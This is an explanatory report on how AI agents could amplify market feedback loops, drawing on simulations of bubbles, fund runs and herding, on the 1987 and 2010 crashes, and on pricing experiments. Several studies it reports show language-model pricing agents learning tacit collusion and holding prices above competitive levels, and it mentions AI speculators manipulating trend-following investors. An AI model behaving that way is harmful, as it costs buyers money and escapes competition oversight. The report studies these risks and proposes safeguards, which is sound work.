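*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It tested 15 language models in a simulated asset market with a reinforcing loop. Six agents forecast the price for 50 periods. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 and the interest rate is 5 percent, so the asset is worth 60. The simulation sets each period's price by adding 3 to the agents' average forecast for the next period and dividing the sum by 1.05, so higher forecasts produce higher prices.

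The next price depends on how the agents forecast. Suppose the price has just risen from 60 to 70. If all six agents forecast 70, the new price is 69.5, and the deviation slowly fades. If they expect the price to keep rising by 10 a period, they forecast 90, because their forecast is for two periods after the last price they know. The new price is then about 89. The loop's gain is just below one when the agents forecast the last price, but when they follow the trend, the loop amplifies the rise.

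When all six agents ran on the same model, 14 of the 15 models behaved consistently, and their markets were calm or turbulent depending on the forecasting rule the agents shared. Google's Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 in every period, and its markets never moved. OpenAI's o3-mini produced a bubble (a price above 300 for at least three periods) every time. People had produced bubbles in five of six earlier markets.

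Saxena and colleagues then combined six different models, four of which had never formed a bubble in a single-model market. The mixed market formed bubbles in about half of 50 runs, some of them after a long calm, as the models adapted to one another. In another test, Gemini-3-Flash joined five agents that followed trends. It began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend, earned more than the others, and made the market more volatile. GPT-5 Mini also switched but calmed the market. Diversity therefore does not guarantee stability when agents copy a profitable strategy. Six agents in an artificial market are weak evidence about real markets, but the experiment does show that predicting what a market will do requires knowing how the agents respond to a rising price, as well as their average r.

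Similar timing matters as well as similar choices. Bernard (2009), in *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops*, proves that if a balancing loop is stable with one fixed delay, it is also stable when delays vary around the same average. However, a loop that is stable with varied delays can be unstable with a fixed one. In the last row of the table, every correction comes exactly half a day late and the swings grow. If the delays instead followed an exponential distribution with the same average, so that most corrections came within a few hours and some took a day or more, the swings would die out.

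People naturally respond to news at different times, since some read it the same morning and others a week later, but agents that all run on the hour respond together. A firm could restore some of the variation by having each copy of an agent run at a random minute. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators might also need to control whether the most important systems update their models at the same time.

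### When only the reinforcing loop speeds up

Most reinforcing loops stay within bounds because a balancing loop eventually counteracts them. When house prices are high, builders put up more homes and regulators tighten mortgage rules. Courts can stop a firm that profits by harming others. When machines replace workers, wages may fall, which makes replacing the remaining workers less attractive. These responses often take months or years because they depend on evidence, hearings, construction or new contracts. AI agents may speed up the reinforcing loops without speeding up these responses.

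In the housing example, suppose a regulator needs 90 days to collect figures and change the mortgage rules. With monthly passes, a price that starts $1,000 too high is $1,158 too high when the new rules arrive. With daily passes, it would be about $81,000 too high if nothing else intervened. The gain is 1.05 and the regulator takes 90 days in both cases, but with daily passes the new rules have to correct an error about 70 times as large.

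A stronger response cannot always make up for a delay. Bernard starts from a theorem by Hayes that gives the exact stability condition for a loop with an immediate effect and a delayed one. Suppose the regulator's correction is proportional to the deviation it measured some time ago. The theorem then implies that the correction can restore balance only if the deviation, left alone, would grow less than about 2.7-fold during the delay. At a gain of 1.05, growing that much takes about 20 passes, or roughly 615 days with monthly passes and 20 days with daily ones. The regulator's 90-day delay is therefore short enough for the monthly market but too long for the daily one, however strong the rules are. In the daily market, a correction that is too weak lets prices run away, and a strong one makes them swing ever more widely.

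Faster agents can also make oversight slower. If agents send 150 decisions a day for review and the reviewers can handle 100, the backlog grows by 50 a day. After 30 days it contains 1,500 decisions, and a new one waits 15 days. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, says such systems could fail if oversight becomes overloaded before people can intervene. It also notes that once agents from different organizations interact, no single organization's controls reach all of them. The organizations then need to negotiate shared rules, which adds another delay.

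People can close the gap by automating part of the balancing loop, as banks did with fraud detection, or by slowing the reinforcing one. To slow it, Hammond and colleagues mention enforced pauses when a system crosses a set threshold, like the temporary halt in trading during the 2010 flash crash, and limits on how often agents can learn from new data. The condition on proportional corrections doesn't apply to a pause, because a pause stops the loop altogether, but somebody has to choose the threshold in advance. Hammond and colleagues also argue that competition pushes trading firms toward agents much faster than the people overseeing them, so a firm that paused alone would be at a disadvantage.

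### Where the simple formulas stop working

All of these formulas assume that the gain and the delay stay the same however large the change is, which is often reasonable for small disturbances but not for large ones. A bank run with a gain of 1.2 slows when few depositors are left, and house buyers reach the limit of what they can borrow. In the markets that Saxena and colleagues simulated, no agent could forecast a price above 1,000, and several models' bubbles rose close to that limit before crashing.

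Limits of this kind can turn growing swings into a lasting cycle of roughly constant size. They can also produce a cycle where the simple formula predicts that the loop will settle. *Multiple slowly oscillating periodic solutions for x'(t) = f(x(t-1)) with negative feedback* (2015) studies balancing loops in which the strength of the correction depends on the size of the gap. It looks for conditions that guarantee a lasting cycle whether or not the loop recovers from small disturbances. A loop that meets these conditions could recover from every small shock in testing and still keep swinging after a large one.

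Prediction is harder still when agents interact. According to Hammond and colleagues, a small change, such as adding a few agents, can abruptly alter how a whole system behaves. In theoretical models, chaos can become the norm as the number of learning agents grows. Chaotic behavior is so sensitive to its starting point that long-range prediction fails. As of 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos among the most advanced AI systems.

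A gain above one also does not imply self-sustaining acceleration, in which a loop keeps raising its own growth rate. In the housing example, the deviation grows by 5 percent on every pass. Each increase is larger in dollars than the last, but doubling always takes 14.2 passes. If someone outside the loop shortens a pass from 30 days to one, the daily growth rate rises once and then stays steady.

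Acceleration is self-sustaining when the growth rate keeps rising without any increase in outside input. This would happen if each doubling shortened later passes through the loop or raised the gain. If the first doubling took 14 days and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 days. That is impossible, so some limit would have to stop the process first. House prices have no obvious mechanism for shortening their own loop. Research might have one, because better tools can speed up work on the next tools, but the outcome also depends on how quickly new discoveries become harder to make.

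## What happened in financial markets, where machines entered early?

Financial firms let programs start trades decades before AI agents existed, so markets have the longest record of what happens when people drop out of a loop. Programs that followed fairly simple rules played a part in the crashes of October 1987 and May 2010. Economists have studied AI agents as traders almost entirely through simulations and theory, because firms still use agents mostly for research and other supporting work.

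### How selling leads to more selling

Many crashes involve a reinforcing loop. When share prices fall, some holders have to sell, either because they bought with borrowed money and the lender wants it back or because they follow a program that sells after losses. Their sales use up existing buy orders, and other buyers withdraw. With fewer buy orders left, a sale of the same size lowers the price further, which forces more holders to sell.

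Portfolio insurance, a strategy that American pension funds adopted in the 1980s, shows how a rule can produce such sales. In a simple version, an investor with $100 wants never to have less than $80, and keeps three times the $20 difference, or $60, in shares. If shares fall by 10 percent, the investor has $94. The difference is now $14, so the rule allows only $42 in shares, and the investor, who holds $54, has to sell $12.

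Suppose that after a 10 percent fall, the sales of all such investors push prices down by another 4 percent. The gain is 0.4, and the total fall is 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 percent. If there are fewer buyers and the same sales move prices twice as far, the gain is 0.8 and the total fall is 50 percent. The same selling rule can do little harm on ordinary days and become dangerous when buyers are scarce.

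By October 1987, investors managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance formulas, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), and a handful of institutions did much of the selling. On October 19, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage loss. In 1990, the economists Gerard Gennotte and Hayne Leland, who had helped invent portfolio insurance, argued that other investors could mistake formula-driven sales for sales by people with bad news, and so hesitate to buy. The formulas cannot explain the whole crash, however, because prices also fell steeply in countries where few investors used them.

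### The flash crash, minute by minute

By 2010, programs also did much of the trading that connects investors. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold much for long. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what happened that day.

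Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. The trouble started in E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index and were then worth about $55,000 each. Standing orders to buy them had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. in New York.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprints the regulators' summary and parts of a New York Times article, identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, it had combined trading by hand with programs that took account of price and time, and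 selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all volume. This trading sped up the fund's program, which treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. Under its 9 percent rule, every 1,000 contracts traded among others called for the fund to sell about 90 more. The program was now in a feedback loop through volume as well as the one through price.

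The futures price fell about 3 percent in four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between related prices, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, so share prices fell too.

Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term buyers bought about 50,000 contracts net, some ten times as much as in the same minutes of previous days, but long-term sellers sold more than 80,000, about 15 times as much as usual. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), used records of the account behind every trade and found that short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, too few to fill the gap. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but bought only about 200 net. Orders to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7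 percent in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its price before the drop.

The disruption was worse in individual shares. Many firms' programs had stopped automatically when prices moved past preset limits, so that staff could judge whether the prices were errors and whether exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some staff feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms withdrew. Others went back to trading by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few buyers left, some orders met "stub quotes", placeholder prices that firms post to meet a duty to quote and never expect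 anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges canceled these trades after the close.

The crash did not require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had on the three previous days, tending to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. In a 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that these firms did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. The importance of the fund's sale is less certain. The market data firm Nanex argued that none of the fund's orders were of the kind that trades immediately, while a later study found that half were. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao,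 with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. In 2016, he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

### How a trading halt breaks the loop

A halt interrupts the selling loop by pausing trades. The CME's safeguard checks whether a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price outside a set range, which was 6 index points for the E-mini in 2010. If so, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers for 5 to 20 seconds, depending on the contract. People and programs can still submit, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then sets a single price at which trading restarts.

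CME Group, which owns the exchange, argued that its pause had helped, because futures stopped falling then while shares, which had no such safeguard, kept falling. CME has an interest in that conclusion, and a single episode cannot show what would have happened without the pause, but the timing supports CME's view. Five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider a trade, so programs probably did much to stop the fall, which would mean that machines had sped up the balancing loop too.

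When individual firms stopped trading on their own, the remaining sellers faced fewer buyers. When the exchange halted the whole market instead, nobody could sell while new orders arrived.

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the 1987 crash. Today a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13 percent fall stops it again, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. During the 2010 flash crash the first threshold was 10 percent, and the market did not fall that far. The SEC responded to the crash by introducing halts for individual shares.

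Halts can also speed up selling, because investors may rush to get out before trading stops. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide rule that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and ended it for the day after a 7 percent fall. The market closed early twice within four days, and regulators suspended the rule.

### What AI agents add to the rules

The fund's program in 2010 could respond only to volume, and people had decided to sell, how much to sell and how to set the program. An AI agent with a standing goal of protecting the fund could make those choices itself. It might read the news about Greece, decide to sell, notice that buyers were disappearing, and slow down. But it might also interpret other traders' sales as a sign of bad news and hurry to sell before them, as Gennotte and Leland thought investors in 1987 could have done.

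Some evidence points toward the more dangerous response. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which language models forecasting share returns extrapolated from recent returns about three times as strongly as people did. A market of such forecasters would have a higher gain if they traded on their forecasts. In the same study, two leading models' measures of sentiment had a correlation of 0.78, so traders using different models might still react alike. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argued in a 2025 theoretical paper that shared data and speed make crises involving AI faster and more severe.

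### A simulated run on a fund

How agents react to trouble also depends on how they learn. *Ex Machina* (2026), a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates investors who can withdraw from a mutual fund. As in a bank run, each withdrawal hurts the investors who stay, because the fund must sell assets at a loss to pay for it.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them decide at the same moment whether to leave. Anyone who leaves receives 1, but the fund has to use up 1.25 of assets to pay it. If W investors leave, each investor who stays receives

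2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the fund's investments do. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, exactly 1 if 20 others leave, and about 0.79 if all 29 others leave, so the best choice depends on what the others do. An investor should leave if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.77, whatever the others do. Between those values, no investor gains by leaving when all the others stay, or by staying when all the others leave.

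Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor. The first kind used Q-learning, in which a program starts with no knowledge and learns by trial and error what each choice tends to pay. These programs trained over 500,000 rounds. The second kind were separate copies of R1, a language model that reasons in text before answering, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each copy read a description of the fund and decided once.

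Both the Q-learning investors and the language-model investors chose correctly when θ was very low or very high. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language-model investors split, although they had identical instructions. Some expected the others to stay and stayed too, while others planned for the worst case and left.

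The language models and the Q-learning investors differed more when the fund could fail completely. In this version, θ is the probability that the fund's investments pay off at all, and the average payoff is the same as before. The language models worked out the average and hardly changed their behavior. The Q-learning investors left far too often, even when staying was the better choice whatever the others did. Each time one stayed and received nothing, its estimate of the value of staying fell by a tenth. After enough zero payoffs, the estimate dropped below the certain payoff of 1 for leaving. From then on the investor rarely stayed, so it had few chances to correct the estimate.

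In a third version, each investor saw only its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ. The language models now agreed on how to decide: each expected any investor whose reading fell below some cutoff to leave. In one round at θ = 0.55, all 30 reasoned this way, but 16 left and 14 stayed because their readings differed. The Q-learning investors again left more often than economic theory predicts, but their different readings kept them from all leaving at once.

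This simulation suggests that copies of one model do not always act alike, and that programs trained separately can learn the same bad behavior. We can learn less from it about how a run builds up, because the language-model investors all decided once, at the same time, and so could not reconsider after seeing others leave. Anand and colleagues also used only one language model.

### Agents that profit from a market's weaknesses

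Informed traders normally keep prices close to what assets are worth by buying what is underpriced and selling what is overpriced. Competition strengthens this balancing loop. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used a theoretical model and simulations to test whether trading programs would weaken it. Their programs had information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how heavily to trade on it. If all of them traded heavily, the price would soon reflect that information and their profits would shrink. Without communicating or making an agreement, the programs learned to trade less heavily, and they earned more than competing traders would.

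Dou, Goldstein and Ji identified two ways trading programs could come to collude. In some conditions, the programs learned to trade cautiously as long as prices were consistent with the others doing the same, and aggressively when they were not. In other conditions, the cause was a flaw in learning much like the one in *Ex Machina*. A program that traded aggressively and had bad luck seldom tried that strategy again. Anand and colleagues note that their own programs' mistakes lost money, whereas collusion raises profits. An owner therefore has an obvious reason to fix the mistakes and little reason to stop the collusion. Programs that set prices for goods have also learned to collude in simulations.

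Informed traders can do more harm when they can set off a reinforcing loop. Some investors follow trends, buying after prices rise and selling after they fall. In 1990, Bradford De Long and three other economists showed in a theoretical model that informed speculators could buy early to start a rise, then sell to these trend followers at a higher price. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate such investors. There is no known case of this in a real market.

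### A simulation of AI wealth managers

Kohli, an independent researcher, built a simulation to test whether shared AI models would make investors sell together. Every simulated client has an agent that assesses 20 shares, adjusts the client's portfolio, checks its risk each day and places the trades. Some agents cut their holdings of shares when prices become more volatile. Others halve them when the client's losses exceed 15 percent. Sales push prices down, which can trigger more cuts. The simulation uses 33 years of returns from real American shares.

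The agents' opinions were very similar. One provider accounted for 80.5 percent of chatbot use worldwide in September 2026. Kohli calculates that at that concentration, any number of agents would have about as much variety of opinion as two independent investors. Even if use were spread evenly over many providers, the variety would rise only to the equivalent of 3.5 investors, because the opinions of different models partly overlap.

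Yet in the simulation, similar opinions mostly moved money from one share to another rather than causing market-wide selling. The risk checks caused the large falls, because they reacted to the same price movements at the same time. Kohli found that over five days, in the worst 1 percent of cases, the agents themselves pushed the market down 1.47 to 1.90 times as far as a traditional automated adviser that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. Doubling the agents' share of the market made the fall they caused nearly 40 percent larger. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents that managed a tenth of the market deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points.

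Three measures together reduced the worst falls by 63 percent, at no measurable cost to clients: varying the thresholds of the risk checks, spreading sales over several days, and limiting the agents' combined trading. Using more AI providers made almost no difference. If these results are right, the dangerous part of an AI wealth manager is closely related to the portfolio insurance of 1987, and regulators could reduce the danger without changing the AI model.

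That conclusion depends partly on how Kohli built the simulation. It used random numbers with chosen correlations as the opinions, rather than output from a language model, and these could shift a client's portfolio only modestly from its usual mix. Real agents might sell far more if their opinions of the whole market worsened at once.

### Could agents make markets steadier?

There is a good case that varied, well-informed agents would calm markets. In 2010, the regulators' staffs suspected that prices had moved so fast that long-term buyers and arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to place enough buy orders. A pension fund's agent could notice within seconds that shares were trading far below their value, check several sources for bad news, find none and buy. If many funds had such agents, the balancing loop would speed up along with the selling. In one simulated market, language models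 behaved more calmly than human traders typically do. They have also behaved more calmly than the Q-learning programs in *Ex Machina*.

Speed and information would not have been enough in 2010, though. High-frequency traders were already fast, but they were unwilling to hold more than a few thousand contracts when the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Somebody has to buy and risk a further loss. An agent can do that only if its owner has given it enough money and permission to keep buying while prices fall, and owners may withdraw that permission just when buyers are needed.

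Variety among agents also matters, because differences in their information and cutoffs for selling would spread out their sales. The split among R1's copies shows that some variety can arise by accident, but Anand and colleagues point out that it also makes outcomes harder to predict.

### How much agents trade, and what central banks expect

Computer programs trade very widely, but general AI agents apparently do not. In *Agents of change* (June 2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. By contrast, Kohli cites an estimate of up to $2 trillion in strategies that adjust to volatility and mechanically sell when volatility rises.

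Individual investors seem to use AI more for advice than for trading. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors by the website Investing.com, in which 62 percent reported using AI tools for investment decisions and 22 percent used them to help with portfolio decisions. Visitors to an investing website may not be typical of US investors. An investor who asks a chatbot for advice and then places the order remains part of the loop and can delay or reconsider, although many investors could receive the same advice on the same morning.

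The Bank of England's warnings have grown more specific. In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee that watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that trading programs might collude or worsen volatility, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026, the Bank was testing whether AI agents would sell together under stress, according to Bruce (2026) in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*. Hall's committee still judged that firms had not deployed agents in ways that posed a systemic risk, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly. In November 2026, Hall said autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify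 volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

These statements are compatible, because the reassuring ones describe current use and the warnings describe what wider use could bring. The Bank's view of regulation has changed more. For years it had insisted that existing rules were sufficient, as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters, but Breeden now argued that those rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. She suggested that markets might need safeguards like circuit breakers, or kill switches that limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse.

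The Bank is also working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Kohli's results suggest that these simulations should test the risk limits firms place around an agent as well as the model inside it.

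## What happens to prices when buying and selling agents respond to each other?

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, above $23 million on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen recalls in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a member of his lab looked for a spare copy. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones was listed at $1,730,045.91.

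Eisen watched the listings for a week and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), so they doubled roughly every three days. Bordeebook's price peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93, as The Register (2011) also reported.

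Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it had to charge more than profnath did. But neither program had an upper limit or adjusted for whether anybody was buying, so customers' refusal to pay could not bring the price down as it normally would. On April 19, apparently after somebody noticed, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If a price of $135 is multiplied by 1.268 every day, it passes $23 million in about 51 days.

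If both sellers had undercut each other, the product of their multipliers would have been below one, and the price would have fallen toward the cost of the book, as it usually does under competition. Economists worry more about programs that stop undercutting at a price high enough to hurt buyers but low enough to seem normal.

### How software can learn to keep prices high

Algorithmic collusion is when pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level even though nobody told it to collude. In a simulated market in Jun Yeong Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), four sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. If they compete, the price settles at 1.33 and each earns 0.08 a round. If they all charge 2.05, as a monopolist would, each earns 0.20. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34.

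That price cut earns the seller an extra 0.14 a round until the others respond. If they respond by competing, the seller earns 0.12 a round less than it did at the high price. Suppose a round is a day. If the rivals' managers take a week to react, the seller gains 0.98 from the cut, and the rivals would have to keep prices low for nine days to turn that gain into a loss. If their software reacts the next day, two days of low prices are enough. Fast responses, which can help a warehouse settle at the right stock, can therefore also help sellers settle at a high price.

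In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists tested whether programs would learn to punish price cuts. They let Q-learning programs set prices against each other for hundreds of thousands of rounds, and prices ended up well above the competitive level. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds, though nobody had programmed them to respond this way.

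*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Stephanie Assad and three other economists, provides evidence from a real market, German gas stations. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The economists could not see which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. A 2020 version of the study put the rise at 28 percent. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted, which would fit programs that slowly learned not to undercut each other. The data cannot show what the programs learned, and the economists could have misjudged which stations used them.

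Other learning programs do compete. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard kinds of learning program in a market where buyers always choose the cheapest seller. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled near the competitive price. Such programs are of limited use to a shop, however, because they take so many rounds to learn. At one price change an hour, even a million rounds would take 114 years.

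### Sellers that run on language models

Language models do not need this training because they have already learned a good deal about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing sellers over 300 rounds. Before each decision, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They did not explain how demand depended on price or mention that the competitor was also a program.

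Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky experiments and said that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, which also brought the sellers' combined profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents with the first version also answered that undercutting sells more, so the extra information in the second version did not cause the difference.

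To test whether the agents' notes affected their prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs at early rounds and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices. The prices also fit a pattern of punishment and reward, in which a low price from one seller led to lower prices from the other for several rounds. The main results held for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

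The effect is weaker with some models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first version of the instructions again produced higher prices, with 76 percent of runs ending above the competitive price but only about 5 percent above the monopoly price. With the second version, most runs ended below the competitive price.

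Lee compared inexpensive models from four companies in markets with four sellers each, using 20 runs of 200 rounds. When all four sellers used Anthropic's Claude, they captured on average 79 percent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. Sellers using Google's Gemini captured 72 percent, and those using DeepSeek's model captured 24 percent.

The markets run by OpenAI's GPT-5 nano failed in a way similar to the Amazon book's pricing. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, so the market followed whichever seller had moved last. The average price was 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05. The sellers lost so many customers that they earned less than they would have by competing, so a regulator who looked only at profits would have missed the harm to buyers.

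Lee's results also suggest that punishment is not the whole explanation. After round 30, Gemini and Claude agents cut their prices in response to only about one new undercut in five. Prices in those markets stayed high largely because the agents had stopped reacting. This could be less stable than an arrangement with reliable punishment, since a seller that kept testing lower prices would often go unpunished.

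### When do differences between sellers bring prices down?

A threat of punishment deters price cuts only if sellers care about later profits and rivals notice the cuts. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive a condition for two sellers that amounts to

δ ≥ T / (T + ρL)

Here δ is what a dollar earned next round is worth to the seller now, and T is the extra profit from one round of undercutting. L is the profit lost in each later round if the rival responds by competing forever, and ρ is the chance that the rival notices the cut. With the earlier figures of 0.14 for T and 0.12 for L, collusion can last if δ is at least 0.54 when the rival always notices, 0.70 when it notices half the time, and 0.92 when it notices one cut in ten. Both sellers have to meet the condition, so one impatient seller can end the collusion.

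Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions mainly with a version of DeepSeek's R1, running each arrangement ten times. They also ran a smaller check with GPT-5 mini. The table shows how far average prices ended up from the competitive price.

| The two sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both value future profits | 22% above | 57% above |
| One values only this round's profit | 10% above | 36% above |
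| One cannot see the other's past prices | 7% above | 42% above |
| Both value only this round's profit | About equal | 29% below |

Differences in patience and information between paired agents lowered prices with both models. But mixed pairs of GPT-5 mini agents still charged more than identical pairs of DeepSeek agents, so a difference that weakens collusion may still leave much of it in place.

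Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program had a stronger effect, with prices ending only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. The language model tried to hold a steady high price while the other program kept jumping between prices, and the two did not settle within 1,000 rounds.

The effect of adding sellers is unclear. Three DeepSeek agents charged more than two did, four charged less, and prices among five did not settle. Keppo and colleagues compared all these markets with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and found that the four agents' average price of 1.63 was 11 percent higher. But the competitive price falls as sellers join. Lee gives it as 1.33 for four sellers with the same demand and costs, which would put the four agents' price about 23 percent above it.

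Some differences between models even help sellers coordinate. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one, the two took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195, but their price was still 21 percent above the competitive level. The larger model held a fairly steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it. In Lee's experiment, markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92 percent of the possible gain from collusion, more than markets with only Gemini or only Claude sellers. Markets with one seller from each company captured only 2 percent.

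Across all of Lee's markets, mixed ones were not reliably less collusive than uniform ones. The effects of particular mixtures are also uncertain, because none remains statistically significant after correction for the number of mixtures tested. Collusion may depend on whether one seller sets a high price and the others can follow it. Mixing different sellers could then remove the leader or the followers, but it could also put both in the same market.

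Gemini opened at the highest price and usually kept prices up, but in mixed markets it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, whose prices were a few cents lower. A seller using Gemini would therefore have a reason to switch models. If many sellers switched, the high price might not last, but the experiment kept each seller's model fixed, so it could not test this.

### What if every shopper's agent chooses the cheapest supplier?

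In these pricing experiments, a fixed formula or rule represented the buyers. Shopping agents would also react to the sellers, and their reactions could cause additional price swings.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each buy a box of gloves every week from one of two suppliers. Each supplier charges $7 a box plus 20 cents for every 100 hospitals that order that week, because extra orders mean overtime. If the hospitals split evenly, everyone pays $8. One week, 520 hospitals happen to order from the first supplier and 480 from the second, so the prices are $8.04 and $7.96. Every hospital's agent then places its next order with the second supplier because it was cheaper. With 1,000 orders, that supplier charges $9, while the first, which has none, advertises $7. The following week all the agents switch back for the $7 price, but their orders push it up to $9, and the cycle repeats.

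Human buyers would do better here because they are less attentive. If only a fifth of the more expensive supplier's customers switched each week, the suppliers would alternate between about 556 and 444 orders. Prices would stay between $7.89 and $8.11, and the average hospital would pay about $8.01.

The problem arises because the agents all act at the same time on last week's prices, so faster price updates could also solve it. If the suppliers updated their prices after every order and the agents ordered one after another, the orders would divide almost evenly and nobody would pay much more than $8. Alternatively, the agents could check prices on different days, or a hospital could sign a fixed-price contract.

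The effect on prices depends largely on how suppliers' costs change as orders grow. A supplier with plenty of spare capacity does not have to raise its price when buying agents switch to it, so the cheaper seller simply gains orders. If larger orders reduce its costs, it can cut its price again and attract still more agents. This reinforcing loop benefits buyers at first, but it could leave them with a single supplier.

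Bichler and colleagues found high prices even in a market where every buyer chooses the cheapest seller. Such buyers should make collusion harder, because a seller that undercuts its rivals wins every customer. But selling agents built on language models kept prices above the competitive level when they saw a full record of past prices, including their rival's, and set one price each round. Prices moved toward the competitive level when agents instead saw summaries of past results and chose a range of prices every 25 rounds. The two setups differed in several ways, so the experiment does not show which difference lowered prices.

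### A marketplace with agents on both sides

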